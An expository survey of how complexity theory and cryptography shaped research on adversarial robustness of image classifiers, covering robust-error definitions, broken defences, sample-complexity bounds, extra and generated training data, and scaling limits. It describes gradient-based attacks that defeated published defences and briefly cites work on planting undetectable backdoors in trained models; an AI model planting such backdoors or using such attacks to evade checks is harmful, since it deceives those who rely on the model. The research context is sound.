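# How complexity theory and cryptography entered research on adversarial robustness

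## The problem the theorists found and the tools they brought

Adversarial robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. The models are mostly classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. A spam filter is a classifier with two labels. An image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs, has ten, including "horse", "ship" and "truck". Good classifiers, trained on labelled examples, label nearly all ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. But an attacker can make the model mislabel a photograph it previously got right by changing the pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example.

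For years researchers proposed defences that other researchers then broke. From 2018 on, complexity theorists (who study what computers can do in a reasonable time), learning theorists and cryptographers looked for proofs about when robust models exist, how hard they are to learn, and what a dishonest trainer can hide in a model.

### Two definitions of robust error

A proof needs a definition of "slightly". The usual definition gives each input x a set B(x) of inputs that the attacker may substitute for it. For photographs, B(x) often contains every picture in which no colour value differs from the original by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. For strings of bits, it contains every string that differs from x in at most r positions. These limits are a convention that real attackers, such as spammers, need not follow, but without some limit the attacker could replace a picture of a horse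 with one of a truck.

Robust error is the probability that some allowed change to a randomly drawn input makes the classifier wrong. Wrong compared with what? Write h for the classifier, c(x) for the true label of x, and D for the distribution that inputs come from. The literature has two main answers:

- Original-label version: Pr over x from D [ some x′ in B(x) has h(x′) ≠ c(x) ]
- Own-label version: Pr over x from D [ some x′ in B(x) has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ]

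Under the original-label version, the classifier should give the changed input the label that was correct before the change, while under the own-label version it should give the label that is correct after the change.

If no allowed change alters the true label, then c(x) = c(x′) and the two definitions agree. This is roughly true of faint noise on a clear photograph. In other cases the two can give completely different results. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of parity, where the label of a bit string is 1 if it has an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Flipping any single bit changes the true label, so a classifier that computes parity perfectly has an original-label robust error of 1, the worst possible, and an own-label robust error of 0.

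Practitioners generally measure the original-label version because it requires only the label that comes with the test image, and nobody has true labels for every possible altered image. But this measure can count a model's answer as wrong when the attack has changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fits. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the best CIFAR-10 model of its time to 74% accuracy under attack, and the curves they fitted to many training runs level off near 90% no matter how much computation is used. They then showed people some of the images that had fooled the model. From this small study they estimated that people would also score about 90%, because the original label no longer fitted the remaining images. A model as good as a person would therefore still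 have a measured robust error of about 10%.

Gourdeau and colleagues and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prefer the own-label version because it is the only one in which an adversarial example must be an actual mistake. (They also identify a third version, which compares h(x′) with the model's own earlier answer h(x) and ignores the true label.) But the own-label version can be too strict. Suppose that the first two bits are equal in all the data, and that the true label is either bit one or bit two. No number of examples can determine which, because both rules give the same label on ordinary inputs. An attacker who flips one of the two bits creates an input on which the two rules give different labels, and Gourdeau and colleagues prove that every classifier then has a robust error of at least 1/2 against one of the rules.

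### An arms race, and the people who wanted out of it

The weakness is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to 2004, when work on spam showed that a few well-chosen changes could get an email past a simple filter and leave it readable. Spammers misspelled the words that counted against them and added words common in legitimate mail. In 2005 they moved the text into attached images. Filter designers responded by extracting the text from the images and keeping fingerprints of known spam images. Spammers then covered the images in random noise, much like the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots.

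In 2014, Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention to deep image classifiers' errors on photographs altered too slightly for people to notice. In most attacks on these networks, the attacker computes the gradient, which is how the model's error would change with each pixel, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. Many defences published over the next few years worked by making the gradient unusable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on unusable gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

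Their methods were often simple. Some defences first passed the image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient but barely altered the picture. The attackers ran this step as designed but treated it as doing nothing when they computed the gradient. Adversarial training held up best of the nine defences. In this method, the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Under attack, the defended model kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where that kind of model normally scores about 95%.

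Athalye and colleagues also pointed out that an attacker has to find only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can. Experiments cannot show this because they cover only the attacks that someone has thought of.

Cryptographers had faced this predicament themselves. They escaped it by defining exactly what an attacker may do and what counts as success, then proving that any successful attack, including those nobody has invented yet, would also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is infeasible to solve. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of that approach, gave an invited lecture, *Cryptography & Machine Learning*, in August 2018 at CRYPTO, the field's main annual conference. Goldwasser recalled the cryptography of 1981 as "art rather than a science" and compared the situation in machine learning to the early days of side-channel attacks, which extract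 a secret key from physical traces such as a device's running time or power use. The slides list adversarial examples among the problems that cryptography was not yet addressing but could help with, because cryptographers have long experience in modelling adversaries mathematically. The slides' "holy grail" is a model that an attacker can fool only by solving a cryptographically hard problem. Windows on Theory's *Beyond CRYPTO workshop* (2018) announced a workshop attached to the same conference, where Aleksander Madry, whose group had developed the form of adversarial training that survived attacks best, would speak to theorists about machine learning and security.

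Cryptography and machine learning had been connected before. As Goldwasser (2020) wrote in *The Emerging Role of Cryptography in Trustworthy AI*, a success in one field often gave the other an example of an impossible task. In the 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved that if the RSA encryption scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn certain fairly simple functions from examples. In the 1990s, finding a hidden rule from noisy parities, a learning problem no one had solved, became a foundation for new cryptography.

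The first paper to connect adversarial examples with limits on computation came from outside cryptography. Sébastien Bubeck and Ilya Razenshteyn of Microsoft Research and Eric Price of the University of Texas at Austin worked on algorithms and learning theory. In May 2018, in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018), they observed that attackers seemed to be winning the arms race with defenders, and asked whether the defenders might be attempting something that no efficient algorithm can do. The cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT took up the question with Akshay Degwekar, and their results were merged with Preetum Nakkiran's in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019). When Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan later turned to dishonest trainers, they and their colleagues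 warned of a similar arms race. They wrote in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) that without formal definitions, experiments on hiding and detecting backdoors can turn into "cat-and-mouse games".

### The tools

**Efficient computation.** An algorithm is efficient if its running time stays below some fixed power of the length of its input. For a string of 100 bits, checking every string that differs from it in at most two places takes 5,051 checks, and for a string of n bits the number grows roughly as n². Checking every string of 100 bits takes 2¹⁰⁰ checks, about 10³⁰, and each further bit doubles the number, so only the search for nearby strings is efficient. The definition is coarse, as Degwekar and colleagues warn, because an algorithm with a running time of n¹⁰⁰ also qualifies as efficient.

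Two distributions are **computationally indistinguishable** if no efficient algorithm can tell samples of one from samples of the other with more than a negligible advantage. In symbols, for every efficient test T that outputs 0 or 1, the difference | Pr[T(X) = 1] − Pr[T(Y) = 1] | shrinks faster than 1/nᶜ for every constant c. For an example of a pair that is easy to tell apart, let X be a string of fair coin flips, and let Y be the same except that its last bit always repeats its first. A test that outputs 1 when the first and last bits are equal does so half the time on X and always on Y, an advantage of 1/2. Two distributions can differ far more than these do and still be computationally indistinguishable.

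A **one-way function** is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random outputs. Multiplication is the standard candidate. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product in a realistic time. Nearly all of cryptography requires that one-way functions exist, so cryptographers call their existence a minimal assumption.

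A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that looks random to every efficient test. Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub designed one that works by repeated squaring. A small example uses the primes 7 and 11, whose product is 77. It starts from 4 and keeps squaring, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9 and then 4 again. The generator outputs 0 for each even number and 1 for each odd one, so the output repeats 0011. The pattern is obvious here, but with primes of hundreds of digits, telling the output from coin flips would require solving a problem closely related to factoring.

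A digital signature is a tag on a message that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check with the matching public key. A phone, for example, checks the manufacturer's signature on a software update before installing it. A criminal who has collected thousands of signed updates still cannot sign a new one. Cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function.

**Error-correcting codes** add redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after damage. A simple code repeats each bit three times, so that 1 becomes 111. If one bit flips and 101 arrives, a majority vote restores the 1. Better codes can correct flips in a constant fraction of all positions while lengthening the message only by a constant factor. These codes are relevant to adversarial robustness because an attacker who alters some bits of an input causes the same kind of damage.

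Error-correcting codes have been proved to exist, but the other tools, such as one-way functions, pseudorandom generators and digital signatures, have not. If P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, then none of these three can exist. Quanta Magazine still described P versus NP as open in December 2026. Even a proof that P and NP differ would show only that some problems are hard in the worst case, while cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical random instances. Most theorems in this area therefore assume that one-way functions exist, or assume something stronger. Cryptographers accept these assumptions because they have withstood decades of attempts to refute them, and because bank transfers and software updates already depend on them.

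### Five possible worlds

Bubeck and colleagues listed four possible explanations for why every known classifier had adversarial examples. In November 2018 the same three, now with Yin Tat Lee, pointed out a case they had missed: Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, noted that a robust classifier might exist and yet be infeasible to run. Degwekar and colleagues arranged the result as five "worlds" that a classification task might belong to:

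1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but no efficient one does.
3. An efficient robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too much data.
4. A modest amount of data is enough, but learning from it takes too much computation.
5. An efficient way to learn a robust classifier exists, and nobody has found it yet.

Different tasks can belong to different worlds. A theorem that places one artificial task somewhere on the list does not place photographs there.

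The case for the bleakest world comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In a uniformly random string of 10,000 bits, the number of ones is nearly always close to 5,000, with a standard deviation of only 50. Suppose a classifier errs on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, which are those with fewer than about 4,884. An attacker who changes 117 ones into zeros, little more than 1% of the bits, can move any string with 5,000 ones or fewer into that group. This raises the error from 1% to 50%, and twice as many changes raise it to 99%.

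Arranging the mistakes differently would not make them harder to reach. An isoperimetric inequality from the 1960s shows that, among all sets that contain 1% of the strings, a ball-shaped one like this has the fewest other strings close to it. For strings of n bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculate that about 1.17√n flips are enough to raise the error rate from 1% to 50%, whatever the task and classifier. The fraction of bits that the attacker needs to flip therefore shrinks as inputs get longer. They count errors by the own-label version, so the changed inputs really are misclassified.

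Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to a large family of spaces, including spheres, Gaussian distributions and all inputs whose coordinates are independent. These spaces all have concentration of measure, which means that once a set contains half of the probability, nearly every point lies close to it. The proof uses this property twice. If a classifier's mistakes are not too rare, at least half of the space lies close to them, and almost every point lies close to that half. Almost every input is therefore close to a mistake, unless the classifier makes practically no errors to begin with.

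The standard reply is that people classify photographs robustly. If so, a robust classifier for photographs exists, and it is presumably efficient, since brains do the job in a fraction of a second. That would rule out the first two worlds for this task. The geometric argument is correct, but photographs are nothing like uniformly random strings: almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) made this point precise in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They proved that, except in trivial cases such as a classifier that always gives the same answer, a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class keeps nearly all its probability in a region whose volume is exponentially small in the dimension. (The data are "concentrated" here in nearly the opposite sense from the geometric argument, packed into a tiny part of the space.) They also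 proved that a robust classifier does exist if every class has such a region and the regions stay apart even after each is enlarged by twice the attacker's reach. The proof doesn't show how to learn the classifier, so it leaves the other worlds open.

People are less immune to adversarial changes than the reply suggests. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that faint changes designed to mislead networks also shift what people report seeing. No one has attacked a person the way researchers attack a network, by computing gradients through the whole visual system, and people might do worse against such an attack. Networks trained for robustness also do not seem to be robust in the same way people are. Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*,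 created 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to judge them. The classifiers predicted people's answers better than chance, but clearly less well than the majority view of other people did. Still, the reply requires only that people make few errors under small changes, and the evidence for that is fairly strong.

A pseudorandom generator gives a simple example of a task where a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run. Let one class be uniformly random strings of 1,000 bits, and the other the outputs of a generator that stretches 500 bits to 1,000. There are at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs, and fewer than 2⁴⁷⁰ strings lie within 100 flips of each, so a random string has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being that close to any output. Someone with unlimited time could compare an input with every output, answer "generated" if one lay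 within 50 flips, and almost always be right, even after an attacker had flipped 50 bits. But by the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing. The task has a weakness as a model of adversarial examples, because efficient classifiers fail on it even without an attacker. Degwekar and colleagues removed that weakness by constructing tasks that have an efficient ordinary classifier but no efficient robust one.

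Theorists have also built tasks for the two worlds in which learning is the obstacle. One task is to tell two Gaussian clouds apart, which can take far more data if the answer must be robust. In another, from the first paper by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, robust learning takes too much computation for a broad class of algorithms.

The only conclusive evidence that a good method exists would be the method itself, and all the work on defences amounts to a search for it. This work raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 47% in 2018 to 74% in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance by enlarging current methods would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which would take 25,000 of the best processors then on sale about 3,000 years.

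## How much more data robust learning needs

A training set large enough for ordinary accuracy may be too small for robustness. The best ordinary classifiers learn CIFAR-10 almost perfectly from its 50,000 training photographs, and most researchers who built defences tacitly assumed that these photographs were also enough to train a robust model. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) questioned this assumption with theorems and experiments.

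This research began with an odd result from adversarial training, the best defence of the time. An adversarially trained network was right almost every time on its training photographs, even under attack. On new photographs, it was right about 87% of the time without an attacker and 47% of the time with one. The training had produced robustness, but mostly around the photographs in the training set. This is overfitting, and the usual remedy is more data.

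### Two overlapping clouds

Photographs are too complicated to calculate exactly how much more data robust learning needs, so Schmidt and colleagues did the calculation for an artificial task. A hidden vector θ has d coordinates and length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. Each example has a label y, set to 1 or −1 by a coin flip, and an input equal to yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The two classes therefore form round clouds centred on θ and −θ. The learner sees labelled examples but not θ. The attacker may change every coordinate of a new input by up to ε, and the classifier should still give the original label.

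The theorems concern noise of order d^(1/4). This is much larger than the signal in any one coordinate, but a single training example is still enough to reach an ordinary error of 1%.

If d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5, the sign of a single coordinate points to the right class only 58% of the time. A learner given one example multiplies it by its label to get w. To classify a new input x, the learner multiplies w and x coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products and answers with the sign of the total. For inputs from the first class, the total averages 10,000, because θ contributes 1 per coordinate. The noise gives the total a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the sign is wrong for fewer than one input in 10,000.

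But w consists mostly of noise. Its coordinates have an average size of about 4.1, while those of θ have size 1. An attacker who knows w can shift every coordinate of x by 1/4 in whichever direction lowers the total. This lowers the total by 10,000 × 4.1 × 1/4, or about 10,200, which cancels the signal. The robust error is then about one half, no better than that of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

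A robust classifier exists for this task. If the learner knew θ and used it in place of w, the total would still average 10,000, the same attack would remove only 2,500, and the standard deviation would be 500. The learner can get closer to θ by multiplying several examples by their labels and averaging the results, because the noise partly cancels. Averaging three examples brings the robust error below 1% here. With 100 million coordinates, and σ raised to 50 to match, one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but robust accuracy requires about 120 examples.

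Averaging n examples cuts the noise in w to σ/√n, and the attack stops working once ε times that noise falls below roughly 1. This requires about ε²σ² examples, which is of order ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples is enough for a robust error of 1%, for any ε up to 1/4. Changes smaller than d^(−1/4)/4 require no extra data.

The full version of *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* proves that no algorithm can manage with many fewer examples, however much computation it uses. Suppose that each coordinate of θ comes from a standard Gaussian. After n examples, the best estimate of θ is their average (each multiplied by its label), shrunk towards zero. When n is much smaller than σ², the coordinates of this estimate have a typical size of √n/σ. If none of them exceeds ε in size, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every input in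 the first class and add it to every input in the second. To anyone who has seen only those n examples, both classes then look like the same round cloud centred on zero, so no classifier learned from them can do better than guessing on average.

The largest of d Gaussian coordinates is about √(2 log d) times the typical one, so the attack works while n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d). This gives a lower bound of a constant times ε²√d/log d, which matches the upper bound except for the logarithm and the constants. The proof also shows that one fixed change per class defeats every classifier trained on those examples. Researchers had already noticed that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and the same happens even in this very simple task.

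The gap between ordinary and robust learning widens with the dimension. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and an ImageNet photograph at the usual size consists of 150,528, which is 49 times as many. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, the upper bound therefore grows sevenfold, and the lower bound grows a little less than fivefold because of its logarithm.

Neither bound gives the number of photographs needed in practice. The constants matter a lot at realistic sizes. With ε = 1/4, the lower bound does not even rule out robust learning from a single example until d reaches roughly a million. Schmidt and colleagues also give two reasons the bound might not apply to real images. The noise in them may be much smaller than d^(1/4), or an algorithm may start with correct assumptions about what images look like. The bound applies only to algorithms that have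 to work for most possible values of θ, which no practical classifier needs to do.

### A task where rounding removes the gap

Schmidt and colleagues' other task is almost the same for ordinary learning. Each coordinate of the hidden vector θ is again 1 or −1, but now the same is true of the inputs. Each coordinate of an input matches the corresponding coordinate of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ and has the opposite sign otherwise. When τ is of order d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for an ordinary error of 1%.

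With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, each coordinate is right 60% of the time. Two inputs from the same class agree in about 5,200 positions, and two from opposite classes agree in about 4,800. The standard deviation is about 50, so a classifier can compare a new input with one stored example, assign it the same class if they agree in more than 5,000 positions and the opposite class otherwise, and almost never be wrong.

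The attacker may again shift every coordinate by up to ε, which here can be any number below 1. Tiny shifts are enough to defeat a linear classifier, which adds up products as before. The agreements outnumber the disagreements by only 400, so a shift of 0.04 in each of the 10,000 coordinates cancels the lead. Schmidt and colleagues prove that linear classifiers need far more data for robustness in this task too, and that no amount of data will help them once ε exceeds 3τ.

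But the learner can undo the attack by replacing each coordinate with its sign. Every coordinate was 1 or −1 before the attack, and a shift of less than 1 cannot change its sign, so this restores the original input exactly. One example is then enough for a robust error of 1%. Rounding doesn't help in the Gaussian task because the inputs can take any value, and the learner cannot tell an attacker's small shift from ordinary noise.

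So two tasks can need the same amount of data for ordinary learning and very different amounts for robust learning. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, resembles the second task because nearly all of its pixels are black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed thresholding layer at the front of an MNIST network, ordinary training alone gave nearly the best robustness then known against pixel changes of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs whose colours take many intermediate values. They suspect that thresholding also explains why many earlier defences did well on MNIST. If so, doing well on MNIST was poor evidence that a defence would work on photographs.

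Their other experiments measured how much data robust learning needs in practice. They trained networks on larger and larger subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and then attacked the networks by changing the test images by various amounts. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took many more training examples under attack than without one. SVHN is the most informative because it is large enough for accuracy to level off, and ordinary accuracy did so well before robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 has too few photographs to show this. The Gaussian theorem rules out a method that needs less data for its own task, but these experiments don't, because they tested only particular networks under adversarial training.

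### When the attacker can flip bits

Rounding works only because the attacker in the binary task cannot turn a 1 into a −1. Gourdeau and colleagues studied attackers who can flip bits and found that even a very simple family of rules is then hard to learn robustly.

The rules are monotone conjunctions, which label a string of n bits 1 if every bit in a chosen subset is 1, and 0 otherwise. Learning one from random strings is easy in the ordinary sense. The learner starts by assuming that every bit is in the subset, then removes any bit that is 0 in an example labeled 1.

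Now suppose each string has 1,000 random bits, and its label is 1 if 40 particular bits are all 1 and 0 otherwise. Only about one string in a trillion has the label 1, so a million examples will almost certainly all have the label 0, and the learner can't tell from them which 40 bits matter. It can still get almost perfect ordinary accuracy by always answering 0. But Gourdeau and colleagues count errors by the own-label version, in which the right answer for a changed input is its new true label. At least half of all strings have 20 or more ones among the 40 relevant bits, so an attacker who knows the rule can change such a string's label to 1 by flipping at most 20 bits, 2% of the string.

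The proof uses two rules that share no bits and follows the same argument as the example of the two equal bits. The million examples fit both rules, and for about half of all strings the attacker can reach a string on which the rules disagree. Every classifier therefore has a robust error of about 1/4 or more against at least one of the rules.

The argument works only if there are so many relevant bits that the learner never sees label 1, and the attacker can flip about half of them. Both become possible once the attacker's budget grows faster than log n, and then no polynomial number of examples is enough. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that polynomially many examples suffice if the budget is O(log n), meaning at most a constant times log n. For example, a rule with 10 relevant bits gives label 1 to about one string in 1,000, so 20,000 examples contain about 20 such strings. Each of these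 eliminates about half of the remaining irrelevant bits, and the learner soon knows the rule exactly. The learner can't identify a rule with 40 relevant bits this way, but it can safely always answer 0, because an attacker with only three flips can reach label 1 from just one string in 100 million. The result holds for uniformly random strings and any other distribution in which flipping one bit never changes a string's probability by more than a constant factor.

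These budgets are much smaller than the roughly √n flips that let the attacker of Diochnos and colleagues reach a mistake in any classifier that errs on 1% of strings. The attacker here exploits what the learner has had no chance to observe, rather than the geometry of the space as theirs does. A learner who could choose strings and ask for their labels would need only about n questions, because it could start from the string of all ones, set one bit at a time to 0 and see whether the label changes.

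The impossibility of learning this task from a reasonable amount of data depends heavily on how robust error is defined. Under the original-label definition, a classifier that always answers 0 is almost perfect in the example with 40 relevant bits, because flips can't change its answer and nearly every original label is 0. This definition makes the task trivial, but it also gives the true rule a robust error of about 56% against 20 flips. Bubeck and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of examples is enough for a wide range of tasks under this definition. The two definitions mostly agree for photographs, and the Gaussian task is probably the better guide there. The conjunctions are closer to filters for fraud or malware, where a rare combination of features changes the true label and an attacker can look for that combination.

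Gourdeau and colleagues also show that if the learner can assume nothing about where the inputs come from, an attacker who can make a single flip prevents robust learning from polynomially many examples for every nontrivial family of rules. A family is trivial if it contains only one rule, or only two rules that disagree on every input.

### Extra photographs without labels

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) argued that most of the extra data needed for robustness can be unlabeled. This makes the data cheaper to collect, since labels are the expensive part. Robustness mainly requires a classifier to give the same answer on a natural input and on inputs close to it, which can be checked without labels.

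They proved this for the Gaussian task. The learner first trains an ordinary classifier on a few labelled examples. It then uses that classifier to guess labels for a large unlabelled set, and averages the unlabelled examples, each multiplied by its guessed label. Each wrong guess cancels a right one, but as long as the first classifier is right clearly more than half the time, the average still points along θ, and the noise shrinks as the set grows. The total number of examples must be of the same order as before, ε²√d in the simplest case, but the learner needs only as many labels as in ordinary learning. The method also tolerates irrelevant inputs, but if only a tenth of the unlabelled examples belong to the task, the learner needs ten times as many relevant ones.

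For CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 extra pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the huge unsorted collection that CIFAR-10 itself came from. A classifier picked out the pictures most likely to belong to the ten classes, and an ordinary network labeled them. Adversarial training on the enlarged set gave 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the best previous method using only CIFAR-10. Accuracy without an attack also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The model later scored 59.5% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks.

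Three comparisons in the paper help separate the effect of the extra data from other causes. Ordinary training on the same extra pictures gave 96.4% accuracy without an attack and 0% with one, so the pictures improve robustness only if the training method aims at it. Stronger data augmentation, which makes new training pictures by cropping, masking or recolouring old ones, added essentially nothing to accuracy under attack. The 531,000 additional photographs in SVHN come with labels, which the researchers could hide to measure how much the labels help. Accuracy under attack was 75.3% without these photographs, 86.0% with the photographs alone and 86.4% with the photographs and their labels.

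Returns diminished quickly, however. The first 100,000 extra images for CIFAR-10 produced about half of the gain from all 500,000, although the researchers caution that they did not tune the training separately for each amount.

### Generated images

Suitable photographs are limited, so researchers turned to pictures from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare results for adversarial training with different numbers of generated images:

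| Generated images | Network | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet, 34 layers | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WideResNet, 28 layers | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WideResNet, 28 layers | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WideResNet, 70 layers | 70.7% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 71.3% |

The first three rows come closest to isolating the effect of extra data, because the networks are equally wide and the ones trained with extra images are slightly shallower. The gain is 12 percentage points. The runs with more images also lasted longer, but longer training alone does not explain the gain, because without extra images, adversarially trained networks begin to lose robustness on new photographs if training goes on too long.

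The diffusion model in this recipe learned only from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so its success does not confirm Schmidt and colleagues' diagnosis. Training a generator on those photographs and then a classifier on its output is still an algorithm that learns from 50,000 photographs, and a lower bound like the one for the Gaussian task would apply to it. The result therefore shows that CIFAR-10 already contained enough information for at least 71% robust accuracy, and that earlier methods had failed to extract it. The generator probably helps because its design includes good assumptions about images, which is one of the ways around the lower bound that Schmidt and colleagues had named. Their practical advice still turned out well, since networks do become more robust when they train on more pictures, but earlier training sets lacked variety rather than information about the classes.

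Bartoldson and colleagues then measured how far this route could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on as many as 100 million generated images of varying quality. To the results they fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The formula resembles those that describe the training of language models. The loss here combines errors with and without an attack. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, while E stays however large both become. Poorer images make both B and E larger, so quantity cannot fully compensate for quality.

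According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are good. By that standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its data. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.6%, compared with the old record of 70.7%. Their best network scored 73.7%, using more computation and about 300 million different generated images. The fitted E is well above zero even for unlimited perfect images, which is why they put the ceiling near 90%.

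### The record, and what data contributed to it

That network still underlies the best result on the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) surveyed the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, and the most robust of the 98 in the main CIFAR-10 category had 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Amini and colleagues made that model in 2024 by applying the method from *MeanSparse* (2024) to Bartoldson and colleagues' network. The method takes a trained network and replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself, so that small disturbances to those values have no effect. This added about 1.6 points with no new data and almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The change might also just make gradients less useful to an attacker, as many broken defences did. AutoAttack offers some protection against mistaking that for robustness because one of its four attacks uses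 no gradients.

Accuracy under attack thus rose by 28 points between 2018 and 2024. The 2018 figure comes from a weaker attack than AutoAttack, so the real gain is slightly larger. About 8 points came from better training methods that used only the original photographs, and about 12 from generated images in networks of similar size. The rest came from larger networks, still more images and the change after training, but the published results are not enough to separate their contributions. Researchers are still finding other improvements that need no further images. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to imitate the diffusion model's internal features as well as learn from its images, which raised the accuracy of the transformer in the table from 71.3% to 72.0%.

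The best model still scores about 15 points below the estimate for people, and a gap remains after the test is corrected. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed 727 attacked images whose original labels no longer seemed to fit, their own network's score rose to 79.5%, but the estimate for people also rose, from about 90% to 96.5%. The human estimates are rough because the judges were three members of the research team.

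Robust models also remain worse on ordinary photographs. The record holder labels 93.6% of them correctly, while Bunzel puts the best ordinary classifier at 99.5%. Part of that difference comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel compared each robust CIFAR-10 model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate.

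Bartoldson and colleagues' formula implies that closing the rest of the gap by scaling up current methods would take impractically large resources. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that the gap persists because networks accept an enormous range of inputs as members of a class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was at least 90% confident that it belonged to a given class, such as cats. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 20. If the images that a network classifies as cats fill nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog has one of them close by.

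Across 18 networks, those with smaller ranges were more robust, as this explanation predicts. But robust networks are less confident in general, typically 60% to 70% confident even on photographs they label correctly, so the method may find a smaller range simply because it requires 90% confidence. Even if the correlation is sound, narrowing the range could either make a network robust or be a by-product of robust training. If the explanation is right, more pictures of cats would help only indirectly, because the network needs to learn to exclude the countless inputs that are not cats.

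## Why a robust classifier may have to be more complex

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a learner may have to choose a classifier from outside the family it started with, however much data it has, even when that family contains a perfectly robust classifier. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) used high-dimensional geometry to prove a related result, that a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all.

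### A robust rule that the learner cannot find

Learning theorists call a family of rules a class, and measure its richness by its VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and each rule gives label 1 to the numbers inside some interval and 0 to all others. For the inputs 3 and 7, some intervals contain both, some only 3, some only 7, and some neither, so all four labellings occur. But no interval contains 3 and 7 without also containing 5, and the same is true of the middle number in any set of three, so the VC dimension is 2.

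A class of rules is learnable in the ordinary sense, whatever distribution the inputs come from, exactly when its VC dimension v is finite. If some rule in the class is perfect, the learner can pick any rule in the class that fits the examples, and about v/η examples are enough for an error of η, up to a logarithmic factor. A learner that always outputs a rule from the class is called proper. Ordinary learning hardly ever requires an improper learner, which may output something else, such as a majority vote of several rules.

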